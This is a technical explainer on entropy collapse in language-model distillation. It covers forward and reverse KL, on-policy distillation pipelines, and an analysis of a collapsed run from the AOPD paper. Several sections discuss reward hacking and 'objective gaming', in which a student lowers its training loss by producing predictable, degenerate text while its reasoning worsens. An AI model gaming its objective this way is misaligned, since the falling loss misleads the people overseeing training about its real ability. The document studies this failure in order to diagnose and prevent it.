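# Entropy collapse in distillation: how a training loss can fall while the student gets worse

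## What distillation optimises and what its loss leaves out

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026) list its main uses in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*: moving a large model's abilities into a smaller one, combining several specialists in one model, and teaching behaviour that at first needs extra context. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Normally the student improves as the loss falls. In entropy collapse, the student's uncertainty about its next word falls far below the teacher's, usually to near zero. In the most awkward cases, the loss keeps falling while the student's text grows long or repetitive and its answers get worse.

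A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. A rollout is a complete text that a model generates in answer to a prompt during training. Distillation compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's, one prefix at a time.

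### Entropy and the two divergences

Write $p_T(v \mid c)$ for the probability that the teacher gives token $v$ after prefix $c$, and $p_S(v \mid c)$ for the student's. The student's entropy at that prefix is

$$H(p_S) = -\sum_v p_S(v \mid c)\,\log p_S(v \mid c).$$

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: zero when the model is certain of one token, highest when all tokens are equally likely.

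The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and it is not symmetric. The forward KL takes its weights from the teacher:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid c)}{p_S(v \mid c)}.$$

It is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher would say. The reverse KL takes its weights from the student:

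$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid c)}{p_T(v \mid c)}.$$

It is large when the student gives probability to something the teacher would hardly ever say.

Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student puts 99% on the first. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. As the student's probability on the first token approaches 100%, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL rises only to about 0.69. The reverse KL is the sum of a teacher term and an entropy term.

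Forward KL is also part of a more familiar loss, cross-entropy. Song and Zheng write the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's as the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. Training doesn't change the teacher, so its entropy stays fixed and lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL.

Both divergences reach zero only when the two models agree exactly. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that, close to that point, the divergences have the same gradient to first order. A student that can reproduce its teacher and starts near it will therefore learn the same way under either. The choice of divergence matters when the student is too small to match the teacher or starts far from it, so only then can it determine whether entropy collapses.

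### Who writes the text, and how the predictions are compared

Discussions of distillation often run two decisions together. One is who writes the text on which the models are compared: the teacher (off-policy distillation) or the student (on-policy distillation). The other is which divergence does the comparing. Zucchet and Linderman keep them apart in a single objective,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t D\big(p_S(\cdot \mid c_t),\, p_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\Big],$$

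where $x$ is a prompt, $q$ is whichever model writes the text $y$, $c_t$ is the prefix at position $t$, and $D$ is the divergence. Any $q$ goes with any $D$. The confusion has an honest origin, since a derivation that starts from a divergence between whole texts fixes both at once: reverse KL over whole texts is an average over the student's writing, and forward KL over whole texts is an average over the teacher's. Token by token, nothing ties them together.

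The argument for letting the student write during training is that it will have to work from its own text later. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions gets no practice at continuing from prefixes that contain its own mistakes, and one mistake leads to others. Song and Zheng cite the classic bound from imitation learning that, under a bounded-cost assumption, an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states can lead to a cost on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps in the worst case.

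According to Zucchet and Linderman, implementations typically do not pass gradients through the sampling of the text. Each update adjusts the student's predictions at the prefixes already sampled and ignores how a token chosen now changes the prefixes that follow. But the updated student generates the next batch of text. The average loss can therefore fall because the student's predictions have moved towards the teacher's, or because the student has started generating text on which the two models agree anyway. The loss curve alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

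### On-policy distillation step by step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, sets out the simplest version of the procedure.

1. The student generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the software keeps the log-probability that the student gave each token it drew.
2. The teacher reads each rollout in a single pass and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens. It generates no text.
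3. Subtracting the one from the other gives each token an advantage.
4. A policy-gradient update, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, give the formulas. For a sampled token $y_t$, with both probabilities taken at the prefix $c_t$, the advantage is

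$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t),$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t A_t \log p_S(y_t)\Big],$$

with $A_t$ held constant while the software computes the gradient. A token to which the student gave 60% and the teacher 30% has an advantage of −0.69; had the teacher given it 90%, the advantage would be +0.41. Averaged over the tokens the student might draw, the advantage is exactly minus the reverse KL. Thinking Machines Lab gives each token credit only for its own advantage and none for later ones (a discount factor of zero), having found no practical gain from looking further ahead.

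The update has known weaknesses. Jia and colleagues work out its effect on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. When a sampled token has a negative advantage, its score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability the student already gave it. A token with high probability under the teacher but almost none under the student therefore barely moves. Most sampled tokens have an advantage near zero, so the student learns almost nothing from them. But the logarithm has no lower bound, so a few tokens with near-zero probability under the teacher can dominate a batch.

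Thinking Machines Lab also graded a real rollout, in which the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer was zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model that solves the question correctly, heavily penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer was not penalised, because it followed predictably from everything before it. The loss scores each token by its plausibility after a given prefix and has no term for whether the answer is right.

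### How much of the vocabulary the loss covers

A full-vocabulary loss computes the divergence over every token in the vocabulary. A sampled-token loss, like the one above, uses only the token that the student sampled. Its gradient is correct on average but noisy. A top-k loss uses the k tokens that are most probable under one of the two models.

Developers do not always use the full vocabulary, mainly because of the computation and memory required: it can exceed 100,000 tokens at every position of every rollout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, explains that its developers used the full vocabulary because sampled-token estimates have high variance and often make training unstable. To keep this manageable, they store the output of the teacher's last internal layer and rebuild the full set of scores from it as needed. *Motif 3* (2026) describes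 software that supports full-vocabulary distillation, but its developers used only the teacher's log-probability for each sampled token.

Top-k losses bring choices of their own, namely which model picks the tokens and what becomes of the probability outside the list. *Micius-Flash* (2026) gives a version that takes the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, the set $U$, and pools all the others into one bucket:

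$$r_T \log\frac{r_T}{r_S} + \sum_{v \in U} p_T(v)\,\big[\log p_T(v) - \log p_S(v)\big],$$

where $r_T$ and $r_S$ are the total probabilities that teacher and student give to the tokens in the bucket. This is a forward KL on text that the student wrote, so "on-policy" by no means implies "reverse". Other versions discard the remainder or rescale the listed probabilities to add up to one, and some truncated losses have biased gradients.

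Training software adds more variants. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that verl, a training library, has two separate settings. One selects the loss, which is either a forward KL on the teacher's top-k tokens or one of several sampled-token estimates of reverse KL. The other controls whether to differentiate that loss directly or turn it into an advantage. Two runs can differ on all of these points and both be called on-policy distillation.

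### Why developers use it

The method spread because it takes little compute and usually works. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distilling Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models in two phases, first on teacher-written responses and then on the student's own. One model scored 55.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to raise an eight-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on the same problems in about 150 training steps, and estimated that further off-policy training would have needed nine to thirty times as much compute.

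In 2026 on-policy distillation became a standard way to merge specialist models. Developers train separate models for domains such as mathematics, coding and search, then have one student write text in every domain and learn from the matching expert. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, presents this multi-teacher form. In DeepSeek-V4, on-policy distillation entirely replaced the previous pipeline's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists NVIDIA as another adopter. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe variants of this method.

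| Report | Teachers | Loss on the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Domain specialists, sometimes the student itself | Reverse KL, sampled token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten | Reverse KL, full vocabulary |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Five | Reverse KL |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Twelve | KL, full vocabulary |
| *Motif 3* | Seven | Sampled-token log-probabilities |
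| *Micius-Flash* | Four | Forward KL, top 32 tokens and a pooled tail |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two | Reverse KL, full vocabulary |

Xiaomi's results are good but uneven. On the 2025 AIME problems, the student improved from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above its best teacher. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, well short of the teacher's 51.7%. On a creative-writing test, it fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. None of this looks like collapse, so collapse evidently doesn't happen by default.

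Some of these pipelines rely heavily on the divergence. The Solar developers use it as the entire training objective and praise it for concentrating the student on the teacher's high-confidence continuations. The Motif developers turned off grading of the finished task during distillation. By default, Xiaomi adds an outcome reward to the token advantage, which gives the student some direct pressure towards correct answers.

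### When a falling loss counts as objective gaming

Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But that probability depends on the prefix the student has written, and a bad prefix can make a bad token probable. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that lower the divergence by writing text that pulls the teacher's predictions towards their own, without reasoning any better. In a controlled test, repeating material sixteen times in the student's prefix cut the divergence by a factor of 63.

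*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Much of the later literature calls this "reward hacking", but "objective gaming" suits distillation better because training often improves a loss rather than a reward.

1. The objective improves.
2. The intended capability or behaviour worsens.
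3. The objective itself favours the bad behaviour.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the first two together an operational signal of over-optimisation, in which the optimised score rises while an independent measure of the task falls. The fall must be measured against a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the policy before optimisation, which in distillation is the student at the start of training. A drop from the run's own peak is weaker evidence, since the student may still have improved overall.

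The third test is needed because the first two can both be met by coincidence. A fault elsewhere in the training code could damage the model while the loss fell for unrelated reasons. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) provides a suitable comparison between two policies, where one scores higher on the objective and the other scores higher on the true goal. In practice, that means scoring degraded and healthy behaviour under the same loss and checking which has the lower loss. The repetition experiment is a partial check of this kind, because it changes the text while keeping both models fixed.

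These tests are stricter than common usage. Wahi counts a case in which a prompt change raised a judge's approval rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge tended to approve, while precision at finding defects did not change. This case fails the second test because nothing got worse. The stall in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) also fails it, because the student keeps getting closer to a flawed teacher and only stops getting closer to the truth.

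Objective gaming differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the loss falls on the training examples but rises on new ones. Measuring the same loss on fresh data exposes overfitting, but under objective gaming the loss can be just as low on fresh prompts. On-policy distillation also seems fairly resistant to overfitting its prompts. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on a single mathematics problem for 20 steps, with 5,120 rollouts in all, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME.

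*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) added a third model, an oracle standing for the truth, to measure the student's distance from the oracle as well as from the teacher. When the student trained on a fixed set of texts, it moved closer to the teacher but further from the oracle, which the paper calls teacher hacking. Generating new text during training mitigated this, and the diversity of the data was the key factor. New text therefore helps with one route to the failure, but the result does not cover a student that lowers its loss by changing the text it trains on, as in *Mismatch Matters*.

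The first test distinguishes failed optimisation, because the objective stops improving or gets worse. Noisy gradients or milder faults in the objective can cause this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates two kinds of error in a reward. If a bad output scores above the best one, increasing the reward can lead to hacking. If it scores above the model's current average but below the best output, training can stall near it for a while. The model may produce the same poor text in both cases, so a single checkpoint may not be enough to tell them apart.

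## A reported case: entropy falls to near zero and reasoning degrades

Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the student's entropy rose sharply, then fell almost to zero, and its competition mathematics scores dropped far below those of comparable runs. They found this while testing a fix for standard on-policy distillation, and they call it reward hacking. The drop in accuracy is clear, but the explanation is less certain because the run mixed two training rules and the paper leaves some details of the loss unspecified.

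### How the method treats each token

Their method, asymmetric on-policy distillation (AOPD), depends on the sign of the token advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage keep the usual policy-gradient update. For all the others, AOPD drops that update and trains the student on the teacher's predictions at that prefix. It takes the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, the set $U$, and lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{v \in U} p_T(v)\,\big[\log p_T(v) - \log p_S(v)\big],$$

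which is a forward KL cut down to 32 tokens. The rest of this section calls this second kind of update guidance.

The case for guidance is that a negative advantage marks a choice as bad without pointing to a better one. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens, while the student gives 99.9% to the first and 0.1% to the second. Under forward KL, the push on the second token's logit equals the gap between the two models' probabilities, here 0.499. Under reverse KL, the gradient on the logit of token $j$ is

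$$p_S(j)\left(\log\frac{p_S(j)}{p_T(j)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right),$$

and the factor $p_S(j)$ at the front shrinks the push to about 0.007, some seventy times weaker. A student that has nearly stopped considering a good token gets very little help from reverse KL in recovering it.

The forward-KL push also avoids the extreme penalties of the standard update, because it can never exceed one, however improbable the sampled token was under the teacher. Early in training, AOPD had a much smaller gradient norm (the overall size of the update signal) than standard on-policy distillation.

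Jia and colleagues also define a more general switch, which applies guidance wherever the teacher's probability for the sampled token minus the student's is at most a threshold $\tau$. The default is $\tau = 0$. At $\tau = -1$ the method becomes standard on-policy distillation, and at $\tau = 1$ every token receives guidance.

### Models, data and tests

The experiments used two teacher–student pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, and the other had an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Both students were base models, so they first had a warm-up of supervised training on OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning data. The smaller student's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of the larger student, one for 1,000 steps and one for 3,000, to compare a weak start with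 a strong one.

Distillation then ran for 90 steps on problems from the DeepMath mathematics dataset, with a batch size of 512. The tests were the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025 mathematics competitions. The main measure was Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the three tests.

### The sweep from forward to reverse KL

Guidance can also use divergences other than forward KL. Jia and colleagues tried a family of divergences set by a parameter $\beta$, which in their labelling gives forward KL at $\beta = 1$ and reverse KL at $\beta = 0$. Changing $\beta$ affected the loss only on guided tokens. Tokens with positive advantage kept the policy gradient in every run, so even the run at $\beta = 0$ combined reverse KL with the policy gradient.

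Accuracy rose as the divergence put more weight on the teacher's probabilities, from 33.7% at the reverse-KL end to 53.4% at the forward-KL end. The higher figure matches the main result for the 8-billion-parameter student with 3,000 warm-up steps, so the sweep almost certainly started from that checkpoint, which had scored 45.9% before any distillation. If so, the reverse-KL run lowered the student's accuracy by about twelve points.

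With reverse KL, entropy rose sharply at first, then dropped abruptly to near zero. The share of tokens receiving guidance fell sharply at the same time. With forward KL, entropy stayed stable and guidance continued throughout training.

Reverse KL alone does not explain this result, because standard on-policy distillation also follows reverse KL, estimated from the sampled token, and it reached 49.3% from the same checkpoint. The collapsed run instead compared the models over the teacher's 32 tokens, differentiated the divergence directly, and did so only where the advantage was not positive. Jia and colleagues ran no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

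### Whether the collapse was reward hacking

Jia and colleagues attribute the result to a collapsed strategy that "artificially suppresses the reverse KL value" without the student reasoning like the teacher. In the terms of the previous section, this is a claim of objective gaming. The fall in accuracy below the starting checkpoint is strong evidence that the intended capability got worse. The evidence that the objective improved is indirect, since they show only that entropy fell and fewer tokens needed guidance. They do not score the healthy and collapsed students under the same reverse KL, which would show whether the collapsed behaviour actually gets a lower loss.

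The guidance share does provide some information. A token leaves the guided group only when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. If the student assigns a token 99% probability, the teacher must assign it more than 99% for it to leave the group. So when the student's probabilities are close to 100% and its advantages are mostly positive, the teacher must assign even higher probabilities to most of the student's tokens.

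The loss on such text is very low. If a prefix has two possible next tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 99% while the teacher gives it 99.5%, the reverse KL at that prefix is about 0.002. The student samples the first token 99% of the time, with an advantage of +0.005, and the second 1% of the time, with an advantage of −0.69. Most sampled tokens can therefore have positive advantages even though the average advantage is negative, as it must be whenever the models' probabilities differ.

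Judging by the same numbers, a collapsed student might stay collapsed. The policy gradient on the first token's logit is the token's advantage times one minus its probability, or 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. This tiny update makes the token even more likely. AOPD's guidance is meant to bring back neglected alternatives, but these tokens don't receive it because their advantages are positive.

Loops are the obvious candidate for such predictable text, since each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another collapsed student that concentrated on pathological, repetitive output. For Jia and colleagues' run, loops are an inference, because they report no repetition rate, response length or truncation rate (the share of rollouts cut off at the length limit). Stock phrases or passages copied from the problem could also be highly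 predictable.

The student still solved a third of the problems, so it cannot have been producing only loops. Perhaps only some rollouts degenerated. If half of them looped for 30,000 tokens and the other half finished in 5,000, the loops would supply 86% of all tokens and dominate any per-token average of entropy or guidance. Or perhaps the student still reasoned, but with too little variety to recover from mistakes. Readers could tell which happened from a few printed rollouts.

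### Whether the loss leaked outside the 32 tokens

Jia and colleagues write the forward-KL loss without rescaling the 32 listed probabilities to sum to one, but their gradient analysis assumes rescaled probabilities "for simplicity". They do not say whether the reverse-KL run rescaled them.

Without rescaling, a student trained with truncated reverse KL can lower the loss by moving probability to tokens outside the list of the teacher's most probable ones, which *SWE-OPD* (2026) calls support escape. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also used a reverse KL truncated to the teacher's most probable tokens, and training collapsed rapidly when the rescaling was removed. So the AOPD run may have failed because of a fault in the truncated loss that a full-vocabulary reverse KL would not have.

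Probability leaking to many unlisted tokens would fit the early surge in entropy, but it fits the end of the run less well. The teacher can give a token outside its top 32 at most about 3% probability. A student that was nearly certain of such a token would get a large negative advantage and more guidance, but the guidance share fell. If probability did leak at first, the student must later have settled on tokens that the teacher also strongly favoured.

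### Which end of the sweep collapsed

There is a further problem with the formula for the sweep. Jia and colleagues write the family as

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\beta = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_M) + (1-\beta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_M), \qquad p_M = \beta p_T + (1-\beta)p_S.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ makes the mixture $p_M$ equal to the teacher. The first term is then the divergence of the teacher from itself, which is zero, and the second term has zero weight, so the total is zero. The total is also zero at $\beta = 0$. Zucchet and Linderman point out that software has to replace the loss with the exact KL divergences at these two values for training to work.

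The formula has to be rescaled to show which KL belongs at which end. If we divide it by $\beta$ and let $\beta$ shrink towards zero, the mixture approaches the student, leaving the forward KL. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the limits as forward KL when $\beta$ goes to 0 and reverse KL when it goes to 1. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), which brought this family into on-policy distillation, gives the same limits. The AOPD labels are the other way round.

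The distillation trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library also follows the older convention, with forward KL at $\beta = 0$ and reverse KL at $\beta = 1$, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). If the AOPD code did the same, the run that collapsed at $\beta = 0$ used forward KL, and the AOPD paper's conclusion is backwards.

That is possible but unlikely. The $\beta = 1$ result matches the main AOPD result, and the loss printed for the main method is clearly a forward KL. The paper's comparison run with forward KL on every token also trained stably, though this is weaker evidence if that run used the same code. The rapid collapse in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* also involved reverse KL. Most likely, the labels are right and the printed formula has its weights swapped.

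The main method may also have used its own forward-KL code while only the other settings went through the mixture formula, with nothing substituted at the endpoint. The guidance loss at $\beta = 0$ would then have been exactly zero, so the student would have trained on positive-advantage tokens alone, with nothing to correct the others. The collapse would then have been unrelated to reverse KL as guidance. The paper's description does not rule this out, but checking the source-code repository mentioned in its abstract would settle the question.

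The settings between the two ends have a smaller problem of the same kind. Zucchet and Linderman show that the strength of the mixture divergence is proportional to $\beta(1-\beta)$ when the models nearly agree. Unless the software corrects for this, guidance at $\beta = 0.5$ is a quarter as strong as either KL. The sweep may therefore have varied both the strength and the direction of the guidance, which makes the steady trend in accuracy harder to interpret than the gap between the two ends.

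### How well the forward-KL version worked

AOPD with forward KL did well. Jia and colleagues compared it with four other ways to continue training the same warmed-up students. SeqKD is further supervised training on the teacher's solutions. ExOPD is a variant of on-policy distillation that exaggerates the teacher's signal to try to surpass the teacher. The version of GKD (generalised knowledge distillation) in these runs applies forward KL to every token of the student's text.

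| Average Pass@1 (%) | 4B student, 3,000 warm-up steps | 8B student, 1,000 warm-up steps | 8B student, 3,000 warm-up steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 41.87 | 36.53 | 45.90 |
| SeqKD | 35.69 | 30.49 | 38.82 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 47.29 | 34.79 | 49.31 |
| ExOPD | 47.50 | 35.41 | 48.20 |
| GKD | 46.11 | 40.90 | 49.65 |
| AOPD | 49.16 | 43.13 | 53.40 |

One entry is corrected: the paper prints 26.11 for SeqKD in the middle column, but the three test scores beside it average 30.49.

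In the middle column, which starts from the weaker student, standard on-policy distillation lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while AOPD raised it by 6.6. The training curves show standard distillation and ExOPD losing accuracy at the very beginning. The stronger student recovered, but the weaker one struggled to. Jia and colleagues' explanation is that a weaker student gives almost no probability to more of the tokens it needs, so penalising its mistakes does little to make those tokens more likely.

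The asymmetry seems to account for more of AOPD's gain with the stronger 8B student than with the weaker one. With the weaker student, GKD scores 6.1 points above standard distillation and AOPD scores 8.3 above it, so most of the benefit comes from showing the student the teacher's probabilities. With the stronger student, GKD is barely ahead of standard distillation and almost four points behind AOPD, so keeping the policy gradient on positive-advantage tokens seems to matter a good deal. AOPD's advantage is less clear when the student gets several attempts. For the 4B student, standard distillation has a Pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four answers is correct) of 64.15%, against 64.07% for AOPD.

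Further runs varied which tokens received guidance. Setting $\tau = -0.2$ limited it to tokens whose probability under the teacher was at least 20 percentage points lower than under the student. These were fewer than 10% of all tokens, yet accuracy was still higher than with standard distillation. Guiding only tokens with advantages near zero worked better, and the default of guiding all tokens with non-positive advantages worked best. Guiding only rollouts with wrong final answers worked slightly worse than the default, so the teacher's corrections evidently help in correct solutions too.

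Final accuracy improved as the teacher's list grew from 8 tokens to 16 and then 32. Shorter lists often gave faster gains at the start, so stopping a test early could have led to choosing a list that was too short.

AOPD kept the student's entropy higher during training, as a remedy for collapse should. Higher entropy does not prove better reasoning, though, so the accuracy results are better evidence. Those results concern a milder problem than the collapsed run. Standard distillation left the weaker student 1.7 points below its start, while the reverse-KL hybrid ended about twelve points down. The comparison between those two kinds of guidance was also made only within AOPD.

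Jia and colleagues also tested whether students kept their mathematical ability while learning another task. They trained the 8B students with 3,000 warm-up steps for another 40 steps on ToolAlpaca, a dataset of simulated tool use. After standard distillation, the student succeeded in 65% of tool calls, and its Pass@4 in mathematics fell from 66.64% to 59.15%. The AOPD student succeeded in 75% of tool calls, and its Pass@4 rose from 67.43% to 68.04%. The GKD student succeeded in slightly more tool calls, 76%, but lost 2.4 points in mathematics.

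The three competitions have about ninety problems in total, so the AOPD student's 0.6-point gain is about half a problem and is best read as no change. The 7.5-point drop after standard distillation is much larger. It fits the idea that a lower-entropy student has fewer alternatives to draw on when training moves to a new task, but the experiment did not vary entropy on its own. GKD's smaller drop also shows that the choice of update matters even when every token gets forward KL.

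## Why reverse KL can favour a low-entropy student

The run that collapsed in the AOPD sweep used reverse KL, so it is tempting to conclude that a collapsed student minimises reverse KL. It doesn't. Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = -\sum_v p_S(v)\log p_T(v) \;-\; H(p_S),$$

with every probability taken at the same prefix. The sum on the right is the teacher's negative log-probability, or surprisal, averaged over the tokens the student would draw. It is lowest when the student always picks the teacher's most probable token. But the formula also subtracts the student's entropy, so spreading probability out lowers the divergence. These two pressures balance exactly where the student equals the teacher.

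The entropy term therefore works against collapse, and entropy falls to near zero only if something else goes wrong. The student may be unable to match the teacher, the gradient may be biased or noisy, the prefixes may change as the student trains, or the teacher itself may change.

### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the teacher gives four tokens the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01) and the student gives them (0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.40). The student's mistake is that it would choose the fourth token 40% of the time, while the teacher would almost never choose it. With natural logarithms, the surprisal term is 2.46 and the student's entropy is 1.28, so the reverse KL is 1.18. The forward KL is 0.46.

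If the student now collapses onto the first token, the surprisal term drops to 0.69 and the entropy to zero, so the reverse KL is 0.69. The training loss has fallen by about 40%, although the student has lost two good tokens along with the bad one and the forward KL has become infinite.

Collapse is still a poor solution here. If the student only dropped the fourth token and split its probability among the other three in their existing proportions, the reverse KL would be 0.013. We still need to explain why training would reach 0.69, or stop there, when 0.013 is available.

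### Why an abandoned token recovers slowly

Part of the answer is in the logit gradients behind AOPD's preference for forward KL. For token $j$, the forward-KL gradient is $p_S(j) - p_T(j)$. The reverse-KL gradient is $p_S(j)$ times the amount by which the token's log-ratio, $\log p_S(j) - \log p_T(j)$, exceeds the average log-ratio over the student's own choices. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) proves both results as a lemma. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which gives these pushes in the example:

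| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Student's probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Push under forward KL | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.09 | −0.39 |
| Push under reverse KL | +0.51 | +0.32 | +0.18 | −1.00 |

From this starting point, reverse KL works well. It pushes the bad token down more than twice as hard as forward KL does, and it raises all three good ones.

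Once the student has nearly collapsed, however, the factor $p_S(j)$ shrinks the push on neglected tokens, as it did in the AOPD example. If the student gives 0.997 to the first token and 0.001 to each of the others, reverse KL's upward push on the second token's logit is about 47 times weaker than forward KL's. If each neglected token has probability 0.0001 instead, the push is about 345 times weaker. The log-ratio grows as the token's probability falls, but far too slowly to make up for the shrinking factor.

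Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, draw the same conclusion from these formulas and add that the reverse-KL push, unlike the forward-KL one, has no upper limit. If the teacher gave the fourth token one chance in a million instead of one in a hundred, the push against it would grow from the table's 1.0 to about 3.2. Reverse KL can therefore produce very large updates against bad tokens but very small ones in favour of tokens the student has almost stopped producing.

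How much the small gradient matters depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that is small everywhere need not mean slow learning. But in a real model the same weights serve every prefix, so larger gradients from other prefixes can outweigh the small one. A sampled-token loss makes this worse because the student draws a token of probability 0.001 only about once in a thousand visits to the prefix. The token advantage is then a large +5.7, so the signal comes in rare bursts.

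### Faulty gradients, changing prefixes and moving teachers

The balance between surprisal and entropy holds only if the software computes the right gradient. Zucchet and Linderman describe a natural implementation that fails, which treats the log-ratio $\log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)$ for a sampled token as the loss and differentiates it directly. The resulting gradient averages exactly zero, whatever the teacher's predictions are, because the calculation ignores how the student's weights affect which token it draws. The policy-gradient update with a fixed token advantage avoids this mistake. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found other implementations of KL losses that do not give the intended gradient on average.

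A smaller fault can also lower entropy. If an error halved the weight of the entropy term in the four-token example, the best student would have probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. It would put 66% on the first token instead of 50%, and its entropy would be 0.84 instead of 1.07. With no entropy term, the best student would be the fully collapsed one. Noise is less directional, but slow recovery probably makes it more harmful, because a chance run of updates can nearly eliminate a token and the gradient that should restore it is tiny.

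Another problem with on-policy training is that the student's text keeps changing, while the usual updates ignore how each token affects later prefixes. Zucchet and Linderman point out that such updates do not in general follow the gradient of any well-defined objective, so training is not guaranteed to reach the teacher even though the teacher is the exact minimum.

However, restoring the missing part of the gradient is risky because it would directly reward a token for leading to prefixes where the two models agree. Zucchet and Linderman connect this part of the gradient to the reward hacking seen with MiniLLM, a 2024 method that optimised reverse KL over whole sequences. Without it, a student can still drift towards easy text, but only as a side effect of updates that each account only for the next token.

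A teacher that moves is mainly a problem for self-distillation, where the student's loss of entropy can pass into the next teacher.

### What happens when the student cannot match the teacher

The conditions above all involve something changing or malfunctioning, but a student that is too small can lose entropy under reverse KL even with an exact gradient, fixed text and a fixed teacher.

An extreme case is a student that must give the same three probabilities after two different prefixes. The teacher gives (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) after prefix A and (0.50, 0.01, 0.49) after prefix B. The best compromise under forward KL is the average, (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). Under reverse KL it is the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one, which is (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). A geometric mean is low if either of its inputs is low, so the student concentrates on the token that is plausible after both prefixes. The teacher's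 entropy is 0.74 nats at each prefix, while the student's is 1.04 under forward KL and 0.68 under reverse KL.

But reverse KL does not always lower entropy. If the teacher instead gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) after A and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) after B, no token has high probability after both. The best reverse-KL student then splits its probability as (0.48, 0.48, 0.05). Its entropy is 0.85, far above the teacher's 0.11.

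Zucchet and Linderman built a toy model with the same conflict on a larger scale. Each prefix is a fixed random vector of 128 numbers. The student multiplies this vector by a weight matrix shared by all prefixes and turns the result into probabilities over 64 tokens. The teacher has separate random probabilities for each prefix. The student has a fixed number of weights, so adding prefixes makes the teacher harder to match. They varied the number of prefixes from 192 to 67,584 and trained each student for 40,000 steps. Separately, they varied how many tokens the teacher effectively spread its probability over, from 1 to 32.

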